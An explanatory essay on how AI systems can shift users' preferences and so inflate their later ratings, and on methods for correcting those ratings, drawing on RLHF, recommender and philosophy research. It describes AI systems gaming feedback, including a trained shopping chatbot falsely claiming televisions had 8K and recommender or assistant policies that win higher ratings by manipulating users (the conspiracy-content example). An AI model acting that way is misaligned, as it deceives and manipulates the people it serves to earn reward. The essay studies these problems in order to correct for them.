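# Correcting users' later ratings of an AI system when the system has changed their preferences

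## What happens when an AI system changes the person who later rates it

A retrospective rating is one that a user gives an AI system after living with the result of its help. For example, a shopper might rate a chatbot a month after buying the television it recommended, or an office worker might rate a scheduling assistant after letting it run her calendar for half a year. Developers can learn more from such a rating than from one given on the spot, because the user knows how things turned out. But in that time the system may also have changed what the user wants. If it has, a high rating may mean that the result was good or that the user has come to want what she got.

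A developer can correct for changed preferences by recording what users want before they use the system, comparing users with similar people the system did not affect, asking raters to judge results they did not experience themselves, or changing the training objective so that it does not reward the system for shifting users' preferences. Each correction catches some errors and misses others. Working out which ones requires understanding how a change in the rater changes the rating.

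### Why developers want later ratings

Developers train many chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare the system's answers and training pushes the system toward answers like those that scored well. Raters usually judge an answer right after reading it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this timing does harm when the system gives advice. Whether advice helped depends on what happens after the user acts on it, so a rater who scores it on the spot has to predict the consequences, and the advice itself influences that prediction. Training on such scores therefore rewards the system for making people optimistic.

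Liang and colleagues tested the argument with simulated shoppers. The shopper had to ask a chatbot about the features of three products, which only the chatbot could see. The researchers scored each conversation 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A language model simulated both the shopper and the rater. When it rated the chatbot immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the purchase score fell below zero. In one conversation, the trained chatbot said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, but neither did. When the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and the purchase score both rose. A study with human participants had similar results.

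There is a good case for waiting, but it assumes that the user's preferences stay the same. Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as a discounted sum of rewards over time, and every reward depends on one fixed set of preferences. In this model, the shopper who wants 8K before the purchase still wants it afterwards. That is a sensible simplification for a single television, but it may not be for an assistant that someone uses every day for a year. If it isn't, waiting removes the error from bad prediction but allows more time for the error from changing preferences to grow.

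### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour anyway. The philosopher Jon Elster made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference, which is a preference that has changed to fit what a person has or can get. In the typical case, according to *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), people scale back their desires to match what is probable or at least possible. Elster objected that such preferences are not autonomous. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not reach them, not because he had weighed them up and concluded that he could do without them.

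If someone asked the fox that evening how his day had gone, he would say it had gone fine, and he would mean it. A developer who looks for lies or careless answers will find nothing wrong with his rating. The problem is the standard he now applies. When an AI system has changed a user's standard, the part of the user's rating that comes from that change, and not from a better outcome, is adaptive contamination.

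### Four routes from 5 to 7

In a simple example, a scheduling assistant fills a user's calendar, and she scores the result out of 10 for work and for time with friends. She gives work an 8, but time with friends only a 3 because the assistant keeps scheduling meetings when she used to have dinner with them. When she starts using the assistant, she cares more about friends than work, so she gives work a weight of 0.4 and friends a weight of 0.6. Her overall rating is the weighted average, 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0.

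After months of use, she rates the assistant again and gives it 7.0. The calendar is just as lopsided as before, but her weights have changed to 0.8 for work and 0.2 for friends, so the rating is now 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0.

In a second history, her weights stay the same but the assistant learns to protect her evenings. Work drops to 7 and time with friends rises to 7. Under the old weights, her rating is 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.0 again. The developer receives the same rating in both histories, even though the assistant got better at its job only in the second.

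A rating can also rise for reasons other than a better outcome or changed preferences. The user may have learned more about the same outcome. For example, she may find out that her friends were not drifting away, as she had feared, and that a project that looked minor mattered a great deal. She then rescores the same months at 6 for friends and 8.5 for work, which gives 7.0 with her old weights. Or she may have changed how she uses the scale. After hearing colleagues complain about their own calendars, she may call a "7" what she used to call a "5", although she wants the same things in the same proportions. This is scale recalibration, and survey researchers have instruments for detecting it that work best with a record from before the change.

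| Cause of the change | Work | Friends | Weights (work, friends) | Reported rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Better outcome | 7 | 7 | 0.4, 0.6 | 7.0 |
| New information | 8.5 | 6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 7.0 |
| Scale recalibration | 8 | 3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 7.0 (formerly 5.0) |
| Changed preferences | 8 | 3 | 0.8, 0.2 | 7.0 |

In practice the causes mix, and a two-point rise could come partly from each, but they call for different responses. A developer should want to keep a rise that comes from a better outcome, and usually one that comes from accurate information, since the reason for waiting is to learn how things really went. Scale recalibration is a measurement error that leaves the user's preferences unchanged. Only changed preferences raise the question of which preferences should count, the user's baseline ones (what she wanted before she used the assistant)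 or her current ones, and philosophers disagree about that.

Shifting the user's weights can contaminate her later rating only if the calendar's two scores differ. A calendar scored 7 and 7 rates 7.0 under any weights, while one scored 8 and 3 can rate anything from 3 to 8, depending on how much she cares about work. If training rewards only the later rating, the assistant gets the same reward whether it raises that rating by moving her weights or by rebalancing her calendar. If it stumbles on a habit that shifts her weights in a way that raises the rating, training will reinforce the habit, even if the assistant has no plan to manipulate anyone.

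### A model in which liking grows with exposure

How might weights move without anyone arguing the user out of them? Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study one simple mechanism. They describe a user by a list of numbers, *p*, that says how much she likes various attributes, and an item (a film, say) by a list *q* that says how much of each attribute it has. Both lists have length 1 in the geometric sense, so only their direction matters. The user's rating of the item is the inner product *p* · *q*: multiply the matching entries and add up. Then comes the step that most recommender models leave out. After each viewing the user's preferences move:

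new *p* = *p* + η (*p* · *q*) *q*, rescaled to length 1

Here η is a step size that sets how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, *p* · *q* is positive and her preferences move toward it. The more she likes it, the further they move. If she dislikes it, they move away.

A user with preferences (0.6, 0.8) rates an item (1, 0) at 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60. With a step size of 0.5, the update adds 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 to her first entry, giving (0.9, 0.8). Dividing this list by its length, √(0.81 + 0.64) ≈ 1.204, gives roughly (0.75, 0.66). She now rates the item at about 0.75, although the item hasn't changed.

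Before the viewing, she would have rated a rival item (0, 1) at 0.80, higher than the item she was served. Afterwards she would rate the rival at 0.66 and the served item at 0.75, so one viewing has reversed her ranking. After four more viewings, she would rate the served item at about 0.98 and the rival at about 0.17. If someone then asked her whether the system had chosen well for her, she would say yes with enthusiasm.

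Dean and Morgenstern prove that this holds generally. If a recommender keeps showing a user any item that she likes even slightly, her preferences converge on that item. Under these conditions, high ratings are almost trivially easy to get, because the recommender only has to find one such item and repeat it. They therefore propose a harder goal, keeping users close to their initial preferences, and show that a suitable mixture of items can roughly achieve it if the catalogue is varied enough.

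The model shows that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, ratings can rise with no improvement in what people receive. It does not show that real users behave this way, because Dean and Morgenstern assume that preferences move toward liked content and do not measure it. They also point out that people get bored with more of the same, which would push preferences in the opposite direction. In addition, ratings in the model match preferences exactly, whereas a real rating is a person's answer to a question, and that answer can change even when the preference has not.

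### When a displayed number moves the rating

The best-known experiments on this point concern recommender systems that tell users in advance how much they will like something. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and asked them to rate it on a five-star scale with half stars. They randomly assigned the viewers to seven groups. A control group saw no prediction. The others saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars that supposedly came from a recommender system.

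Among people who saw the number before watching, those shown 4.5 rated the episode 3.48 on average and those shown 1.5 rated it 2.78. The control group averaged 3.22. The 0.70-star gap between the high and low groups is large, given that everyone watched the same episode. When the researchers described the system as an early version still in testing, the gap shrank to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, so people were not just copying the number they saw.

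In a second experiment, with 197 people, Adomavicius and colleagues shifted some of a working recommender's predictions up or down by 1.5 stars. Viewers who saw an inflated prediction rated their show 0.40 stars above the system's real prediction, and viewers who saw a deflated one rated theirs 0.12 stars below it. Showing an unaltered prediction made no difference compared with showing none. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes after seeing predictions shifted by many different amounts, and each star of shift moved the rating by about 0.35 stars on average.

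The first experiment also tested whether the predictions changed what people liked or only what they reported. Some viewers saw the made-up number only after the episode had ended, just before they rated it. If the number worked by changing how people experienced the episode, it should have affected these viewers less. It affected them about as much (3.43 against 2.88), and timing had no significant effect. The researchers concluded that the number probably acts while a person is forming the rating. With about thirty people per group, they could have missed a modest difference, but the result points clearly toward biased reports.

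Some later evidence, however, suggests that displayed predictions affect what people spend, not only how they answer a questionnaire. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), a review by the same four researchers, describes experiments in which people bought songs at prices they named themselves. Raising the displayed prediction by one star raised what people would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. But they named their prices with the prediction fresh in mind. To show that their preferences had changed, researchers would have to hide the prediction, wait, and ask again. The review notes that little research has looked at whether the effect lasts even a day.

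These experiments are best read as showing that users' reports were biased, while leaving open whether their preferences changed. Such anchoring (a pull toward a number seen earlier) does not fit neatly among the four causes in the calendar example. It resembles scale recalibration because the answer changes while the user's preferences may not, but it affects one answer at a time rather than how the user applies the whole scale. It is also easier to prevent. Adomavicius and colleagues report that lists of top recommendations shown without any predicted ratings produced no discernible bias. An assistant that announces a "94% match" and later asks how satisfied the user was could avoid this problem by leaving out the number.

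### Liking what one cannot change

Better evidence that liking itself can change comes from an older experiment without AI. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught Harvard students to develop photographs. Each student made two personally meaningful prints and then had to give one away. The researchers told some students that the choice was final and others that they could swap the prints within the next few days. Two days later, they asked how much more the students liked the print they had kept.

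Students who could not swap their print had grown fonder of it, relative to the one they had given up, than students who still could. Few students wanted to swap, and only one did. The difference remained about a week later, after the option had expired for everyone. Gilbert and Ebert asked other students to predict how they would feel, and those students did not expect the option to swap to make any difference.

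Students facing a final choice may have chosen more carefully, so Gilbert and Ebert ran a second version in which people learned whether they could exchange their choice only after making it. People ranked nine art posters, then chose either their third- or fourth-ranked poster to take home. Fifteen minutes after learning whether they could exchange it, they ranked all nine again. The chosen poster rose in the rankings of people who could not exchange it, but did not rise significantly for those who could. Scale recalibration cannot explain this result, because someone who has become more generous with high scores raises every poster alike, which leaves the order unchanged.

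The samples were small (25 students in the main comparison with prints, 29 with posters), and the effects were only just statistically significant. Research on whether choosing a thing makes people like it more is also mixed. Part of the apparent effect is noise. If a person's first rating of a picture happens to be too low, she may well choose the picture anyway, and her next rating will tend to be higher even if her taste hasn't changed. To account for this, *Action and Valence Modulate Choice and Choice-Induced Preference Change* compared the change in ratings from before to after a choice with the change between two ratings made before it, and an effect of choosing remained. But *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports no change after people chose blindly between two images they had liked equally. The noise problem is less of a worry for Gilbert and Ebert,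 since everyone in both of their groups made a choice.

If the scheduling assistant declines a dinner invitation but the user can still call and accept, she may keep noticing what she is missing. If it lets the invitations lapse for good, she may come to accept a quieter life and rate the assistant higher as a result. Nobody has shown this with calendars or over months, but an assistant that closes off options could plausibly earn better retrospective ratings than one that keeps them open, even without saying anything to persuade the user.

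### The case for leaving adaptation alone

Not every adapted preference is a mistake to undo. People who move to a small town often come to like living there, and it would be odd to say they must be miserable because they once wanted a city. Bruckner (2009), in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences*, argues that many of the preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates good cases from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of the adapted preference, not by the fact that circumstances produced it.

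The user who now gives work a weight of 0.8 may have found a job she loves and, after thinking it over, be glad that it takes up more of her life. On Bruckner's view, her new weights may then be perfectly good, and a developer who lowers her rating from 7.0 to 5.0 is overruling her in favor of preferences she no longer has. If instead she is dismayed when she notices how little her friends have come to matter to her, her own judgment counts against the new weights.

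This is a serious objection to automatic correction, and it is right that an outcome isn't shown to be bad just because preferences have adapted to it. But the person's own appraisal is harder to use as a test when an AI system did the adapting, because the system has also changed the person doing the appraising. If months with the assistant have changed a user's view of how much friendship a good life needs, and not just how many dinners she wants this week, she may approve of her new weights using a judgment that the assistant helped to form.

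## Deciding whose preferences a corrected rating should express

To correct a rating for changed preferences, a developer has to choose which preferences to judge the outcome by, called the reference preferences. Every correction method assumes some. Scoring outcomes by what users wanted beforehand uses their baseline preferences. Comparing users with people the system did not affect is a way to estimate untreated preferences, which are what the same user would want now if the system had not acted on her. Leaving the later rating alone uses current preferences. A developer who picks a method first has therefore also picked the reference preferences, and whether the system appears to have helped or harmed users can depend on that choice.

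### Three verdicts on one calendar

The user of the scheduling assistant scores her calendar 8 for work and 3 for friends. Suppose she could instead have had one with fewer meetings and more dinners, which she would score 5 for work and 6 for friends. Without the assistant, her weights would still have shifted somewhat by now, to 0.5 for work and 0.5 for friends, because she was about to get a more interesting project.

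| Reference preferences | Weights (work, friends) | Assistant's calendar | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4, 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | −0.6 |
| Untreated | 0.5, 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Current | 0.8, 0.2 | 7.0 | 5.2 | +1.8 |

The assistant did worse than the alternative by her baseline preferences, no better or worse by her untreated preferences, and much better by her current preferences. The last column shows the outcome effect, which is the difference between two outcomes under the same preferences. The assistant's calendar is 3 points better for work and 3 points worse for friends, so if *w* is the weight on work, the effect is 3*w* − 3(1 − *w*), or 6*w* − 3, which changes sign at *w* = 0.5. Scoring the two calendars more accurately would not resolve the disagreement, because the rows use the same scores and differ only in the weights.

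The choice also affects how much of the rise in her rating counts as contamination. With her untreated weights she would have given the assistant's calendar 5.5, so only 1.5 points of the 2.0-point rise come from the assistant changing her preferences. A developer who corrects back to her baseline also removes half a point that the assistant did not cause.

### A model in which the reward function changes

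Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a reward function assigns the step a number. The goal of training is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that makes the total of these numbers as high as possible. The reward function represents what people want and stays fixed.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose reward function can change. Each of her possible cognitive states, written θ, has its own reward function, so the same action can earn 100 points under one and lose 100 under another. The system's actions can change her cognitive state as well as the world around her.

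A cognitive state includes anything that affects how a person evaluates things, such as her beliefs and her mood. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current methods for learning rewards from human feedback do not separate these influences from preferences. The definition is too broad for correcting ratings because it treats a user who has learned that her friendships are fine the same as one who has stopped caring about them. A developer therefore has to separate beliefs from preferences before applying the model.

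Judging whether a system influenced someone requires knowing how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. The natural evolution of θ is the course it takes under this policy, and a system influences a person if it changes that course or its likelihood. A user's untreated preferences are the ones she would have under the inaction policy.

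Let *R*(*t*, θ) be the reward for what happens at step *t* as someone in cognitive state θ would judge it. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step *t*, and ends in state θₕ after *h* steps. Five of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare then look like this, where the system maximizes the average total and Σ adds up the steps:

| Objective | Total to maximize | Whose judgment counts |
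|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *R*(*t*, θₜ) | The person as she is at each step |
| Final reward | Σ *R*(*t*, θₕ) | The person as she is at the end |
| Initial reward | Σ *R*(*t*, θ₀) | The person as she was at the start |
| Natural-shift reward | Σ [sum over all θ of *P*(θₜ = θ under inaction) × *R*(*t*, θ)] | The person as she would have been at each step under inaction |
| Constrained reward | Σ *R*(*t*, θₜ), with only those policies allowed that leave the evolution of θ as it would be under inaction | The person as she is at each step, uninfluenced |

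Final reward is the closest match to a retrospective rating, and it is supported by much the same arguments as waiting. Carroll and colleagues liken it to standard RLHF, where raters also judge after the fact. Real-time reward resembles how recommender systems learn from clicks, since each click reflects what the user wanted at that moment. Initial reward resembles learning a model of someone's preferences once and then training a system against it.

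### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's simplest example, a system can either show a person, Bob, conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown the content −100 and being left alone +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown the content +100 and being left alone −100.

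Under real-time reward, showing Bob the content twice earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone twice earns 20. With a third step, the totals are 100 and 30, so showing him the content scores higher. Over a hundred steps, they are 9,800 and 1,000, because Bob objects only at the first step and approves at every later one. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings with two reward functions where the change cannot be undone. If the person's average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, then over a long enough period every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change the person.

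Final reward favors influencing Bob even sooner. After one step he is already a conspiracy theorist, and in retrospect he rates that step +100. Had the system left him alone, he would have rated it +10. Initial reward and natural-shift reward both favor leaving him alone, because they score every step by the preferences of the Bob who dislikes the content, and three steps of it earn −300. Constrained reward rules out the content altogether.

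One objection is that the numbers were chosen to produce the result. If Bob really minded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would presumably give the first step −10,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then raise his own numbers to protect what he wants, the earlier Bob could respond with an even lower one, and so on without end. The objection does show, though, that adding the two sets of numbers makes sense only if a point means the same thing to both Bobs.

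In another example, a person initially rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. After being influenced, she rates them 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone by 5 points in both states, yet a system that maximizes real-time reward will influence her at every step but the last, because she rates everything higher afterwards. Scale recalibration could produce the same pattern, so a developer who trains on raw ratings could end up rewarding a system for making users give higher ratings.

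Changing how far ahead the system plans does not reliably solve the problem. A system that optimizes only for the next step has no incentive to convert Bob to gain his later approval. But it may serve clickbait, which raises engagement now and reduces the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid this. Waiting longer before asking for a rating involves a similar trade-off.

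### Holding people to what they used to want

Initial reward protects Bob only if he starts using the system before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he stopped being one by chance, the system would try to convert him back, because its reward still depends on his preferences from the first day. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning Bob's preferences every few months might not solve the problem, because the system would have kept them the same in the meantime.

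Their example of a therapy chatbot is closer to ordinary use. If a new patient endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot trained on his initial preferences may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Scoring past outcomes by baseline preferences is less drastic, because it does not push anyone back toward those preferences. But the same problem appears if the scores are used for training, because an assistant would lose points for helping a user outgrow a bad habit.

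Initial reward can still give a system a reason to change a user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it, lose that ambition, and give every further step −10. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there.

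### What the person would have become anyway

Natural-shift reward avoids some of this by using the preferences the person would have developed without the system as the standard. If the scheduling user would have come to care more about work anyway, her assistant gets credit for serving that change. Carroll and others published an earlier method in 2022 that penalizes preference shifts during training and uses a similar standard.

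Natural-shift reward doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone, so it still favors making him a miserable poet. It also gives up improvements that only the system could bring. People use tutors and therapists partly because they hope to want different things afterwards. Natural-shift reward scores a therapy chatbot's results only by the preferences the patient would have had without therapy. If he would never have come to value seeing his friends again, the chatbot gets no credit for helping him value it, however glad he is of the change.

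Doing nothing is also hard to define. A recommender system, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a recommender might show it by default, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. For the scheduling user, doing nothing could mean an empty calendar, a human secretary, or the software she used before. Each could lead her to want different things, so a developer must specify which one defines her untreated preferences.

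### Requiring every set of preferences to agree

If no single set of preferences is safe to rely on, a developer could require them all to agree. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach under some policy,

*EU*(policy, θ) ≥ *EU*(inaction, θ)

Here *EU* is the expected total reward as someone in state θ would judge it. Inaction always meets this condition, so they also require that no other qualifying policy be better for one state and at least as good for all the rest. The system may still change people, but only in ways that leave them no worse off by any of their possible standards. Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. She would come to prefer whichever career she took up, but whether undecided, a cook or a teacher, she would rank staying undecided last. The system may therefore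 encourage either career.

Such agreement is easy to lose. Suppose that without the assistant the scheduling user would have had the calendar that scores 5 for work and 6 for friends, and that the assistant can move her weight on work anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The 8-and-3 calendar fails because it is 0.6 points worse by her baseline preferences. A calendar that scores 6.5 for work and 5.5 for friends passes, with a gain of 0.3 points at a weight of 0.4 and 1.1 at 0.8. But if the assistant could also lower her weight on work to 0.2, this calendar would be 0.1 points worse at that weight and would fail. If the assistant could move her weight anywhere from 0 to 1, it could never trade any time with friends for any amount of work.

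The condition thus becomes stricter the more a system can change people. That seems right as a precaution, but for a very persuasive assistant, inaction may be the only policy that meets it, as is the case for Bob and Derek.

It is also the only one left for Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would say the trainer should nudge her. But Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy content, so any formula that uses only those numbers must treat the two alike. Someone who thinks Diana should get her nudge and Bob should be left alone needs to know more than their ratings before and after the system influences them.

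### Which self has authority

Sometimes a person says in advance which of their preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it for fast food. Whether or not the assistant should refuse, there is a reason to follow her earlier preference that doesn't apply to the scheduling user's baseline weights. Alice foresaw that she would want something else and said how the assistant should respond, whereas the scheduling user only reported what mattered to her that day.

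Giving authority to the user's later self raises a problem familiar from philosophical debates about nudges, design choices that steer people's decisions. One test of a nudge is whether the person it steers considers it legitimate. According to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected in 2019 that this test often gives the wrong answer when a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, because she will approve afterwards only because the nudge changed them. A high later rating from a user whose preferences have adapted has the same weakness.

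The later self need not approve, either. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Bykvist argues that how she feels about a life counts only if she is leading it. Suppose that as a wife she would rate married life 6 and single life 7, and that as a single woman she would rate single life 3 and married life 4. Only the 6 and the 3 count, so marriage comes out ahead.

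There may also be a deeper difficulty, because the wife ranks single life above marriage but feels more favorably about marriage while married than about single life while single. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns that using a person's preferences to decide which life is better for her, and her desires to decide whether a life is good for her, risks incoherence.

Bykvist's standard would compare how the user feels about each calendar while living with it. She rates the assistant's calendar 7.0 and would have rated the alternative 5.5 if it had left her with her untreated weights, so the assistant's calendar comes out 1.5 points ahead. But by her untreated preferences the two calendars were equally good, and the 1.5-point difference is exactly the contamination in her rating. The standard therefore counts as a benefit what the correction is supposed to remove. That may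 be reasonable for someone planning her own life, the case Bykvist writes about, since contentment is worth having however it comes about. It is much less attractive for scoring a system that can produce contentment by changing people, because it would rank Bob's life as a conspiracy theorist, at 100 points a step, above the one he had at 10.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew asks which values should guide a decision that will itself change one's values, such as whether to have a child or emigrate. He proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves and choosing by a weighted average of what they value. For the calendars, weighting her baseline and current preferences equally gives half of −0.6 plus half of +1.8, or +0.6 in the assistant's favor. The average favors the assistant as long as her current preferences get more than a quarter of the weight.

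Averaging suits people who make such choices for themselves, because it keeps them from ignoring either who they are or who they will become. But an AI system can exploit an average that includes preferences it has induced. If the assistant had pushed the user until she cared only about work, her current preferences would favor its calendar by 3.0 points, and a weight of only one sixth would be enough for them to decide the outcome. A developer who wants to average would have to give induced preferences less weight, which requires some way to tell good changes from bad ones.

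### Judging how the change came about

Whose preferences a corrected rating should express might depend on how the user's preferences changed. Elster objected to the fox's contempt for the grapes it couldn't reach on grounds of autonomy. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) says that philosophers had discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice but had hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

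In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable and that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not. AI systems should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes, as happens to Bob, nor prevent legitimate ones, which is lock-in.

Ammann judges whether a value change is legitimate by the process that produced it, not by whether the new values are good. She compares people who all come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he hears it. Another joins a cult that worships jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. Of these two, only the first directed the change and could have stopped at any point. A third person watches one recommended video after another until he is obsessed. Ammann finds his case ambiguous because nobody coerced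 him, but he didn't set out to change either, and the platform may have made it harder for him to stop and reflect.

This helps explain the different reactions to Bob and Diana. If Diana hired the trainer because she wanted to become someone who exercises, the change is largely her own doing, while nothing suggests that Bob wanted to become a conspiracy theorist. A developer can also check whether the scheduling assistant showed its user the dinners it declined, whether she could easily have told it to keep her evenings free, and whether she knew that. If so, there is more reason to count her current preferences. Records of these facts are also a safer guide than Bruckner's test of whether she approves of her new weights, because a change in her preferences does not alter the records.

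Most AI cases will resemble the third jazz lover, because users rarely set out to let an assistant change their preferences, and few are coerced. Such changes can be more or less legitimate, and nobody has worked out how much self-direction is enough to make one legitimate or how to convert self-direction into a weight in a formula.

### Treating preferences as a trajectory

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose governing the whole path along which preferences change instead of searching for one authoritative set of preferences. They think requiring unanimity would often lead to inaction, and that AI systems will influence people in any case. In their model, the system tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, which are layered from momentary wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values.

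The system then tries to improve the person's well-being within five limits. It should limit conflict among her layers of preference, such as when a job she took to support her family leaves her no time for them. She should endorse the path in hindsight, once she has reached its end. The system may shift her preferences only by a limited amount, and it must not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

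The limit on shifting preferences is the most directly useful for ratings. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline policy, and cap both the distance at each step and the sum over all steps. Suppose the scheduling user's weight on work would have stayed at 0.5 under the baseline, but the assistant brings it to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 over three months. The distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6, so a cap of 0.5 on the total would rule out this shift.

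As written, the measure has two problems. It compares averages, so if an assistant is equally likely to push a user's weight up to 0.8 or down to 0.2, the expected weight stays at 0.5 and the measured distance is zero. The cap on each step, which is meant to limit how fast preferences change, instead limits how far they have moved from the baseline, so the assistant could move them the full permitted distance in the first month. Comparing users one by one and limiting the change from one month to the next would fix both.

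The limit on regret depends on the person's preferences at the end of the path. A user who has fully adapted will endorse the path, so the limit catches only changes that people come to resent. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to define the layers, where to set the caps and what to use as a baseline, which in education might be a human tutor. They also acknowledge that comparing with no intervention works badly when a person's existing path involves something like addiction, because the shift the system would cause may be the one she needs.

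### Choosing a reference for a rating

A developer who only wants to know how a system performed can report the outcome effect under baseline, untreated and current preferences side by side. Sometimes all three will favor the same outcome. A calendar that scores 7 for work and 7 for friends beats one that scores 5 and 6 however the user weights work and friends, so the developer can say it is better without deciding which preferences should count. But training requires a single number, so reporting three separate effects is not enough.

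Untreated preferences are the best default when the aim is to remove the system's effect on the rater, because they include the changes that would have happened anyway and exclude the ones the system caused. Baseline preferences can substitute for them over a few weeks, when a user has had little time to change on her own, but they become a worse substitute as months pass. The rating should instead express baseline preferences when the user gave instructions about her future self, as Alice did, and current preferences when she asked for help in changing and could have stopped along the way.

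These are value judgments, and a developer should write hers down before any ratings come in. Otherwise, once she has seen −0.6, 0 and +1.8, she will find it easy to justify choosing +1.8.

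## Scoring outcomes by preferences recorded beforehand

To judge an outcome by a user's baseline preferences, a developer needs a record of them from before the user's first session. For the scheduling user, that record is two weights, 0.4 for work and 0.6 for friends. The developer can use them to compute the score of 5.0 and compare it with her later 7.0. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to get weights that reflect a user's actual preferences and to avoid mistaking noise in them for adaptation.

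### Making the record

The developer first lists the features of an outcome that users care about and the assistant can affect, then describes several levels of each in concrete terms. A score of 3 for friends might mean one dinner a month, and an 8 might mean two evenings a week, so that someone else can later check a calendar and give the same score.

A developer can measure how a user weighs two features by asking a trade-off question. Asking users to rate each feature's importance from 1 to 10 works badly, because many people will say that work and friends both matter a great deal, and two nines don't show how much of one the user would give up for the other. For a trade-off question, the developer shows the user one calendar with work at 8 and friends at 3, and another with work at 5, and asks how high friends would have to be in the second for the two to be equally good. If she answers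 5, she would accept losing 3 points on work to gain 2 on friends. So if *w* is her weight on work and 1 − *w* is her weight on friends, 3*w* = 2(1 − *w*), and *w* = 0.4.

The developer should ask about swaps at several levels, because answers are inexact and the rate at which someone would trade one feature for another can depend on how much of each they already have. For example, someone with one free evening a month may give up a lot of work for a second evening but very little for a tenth. If the answers imply very different weights, a simple weighted average is the wrong formula, and each feature needs a curve showing how its value changes with its amount.

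The user answers the same questions again a week or two later, still before she first uses the system. If the gap is shorter, she may just repeat the answers she remembers, and if it is longer, she may have changed her mind. The differences between the two sets of answers show how noisy her answers are.

The developer then stores both sets with their dates and does not alter them. If the user later changes her preferences in the assistant's settings, the change creates a new record. It also helps to have the assistant plan from one set while the developer keeps the other hidden from it and uses that one for grading. An assistant that plans a calendar from the recorded weights will fit any errors they contain, and fitting those errors will raise a score computed from the same weights.

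Someone then has to describe the outcome by the same features. The user knows her life best, but if she has stopped missing her friends, she may score a month with few dinners more generously, so her changed preferences would bias the feature scores. An independent assessor who hasn't seen her rating, or a program that counts evenings, avoids this bias but can't tell whether the evenings were any good. A reasonable compromise is to count what the calendar shows and ask the user only factual questions about the rest, such as how many friends she has spoken to about something that worried her.

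The gap between her later rating and the computed score is 7.0 − 5.0 = 2.0. If only her preferences changed, this gap is the preference-shift effect, the difference in the rating of the same outcome when the preferences used to judge it change.

### Why old ratings are a poor baseline

Many developers already have their users' past ratings of films, restaurants or products. These ratings are of limited use as a baseline because each covers one item, and a year later most of what a user receives will be items she had never rated. If developers instead record how she trades off features against each other, they can score any item that has those features.

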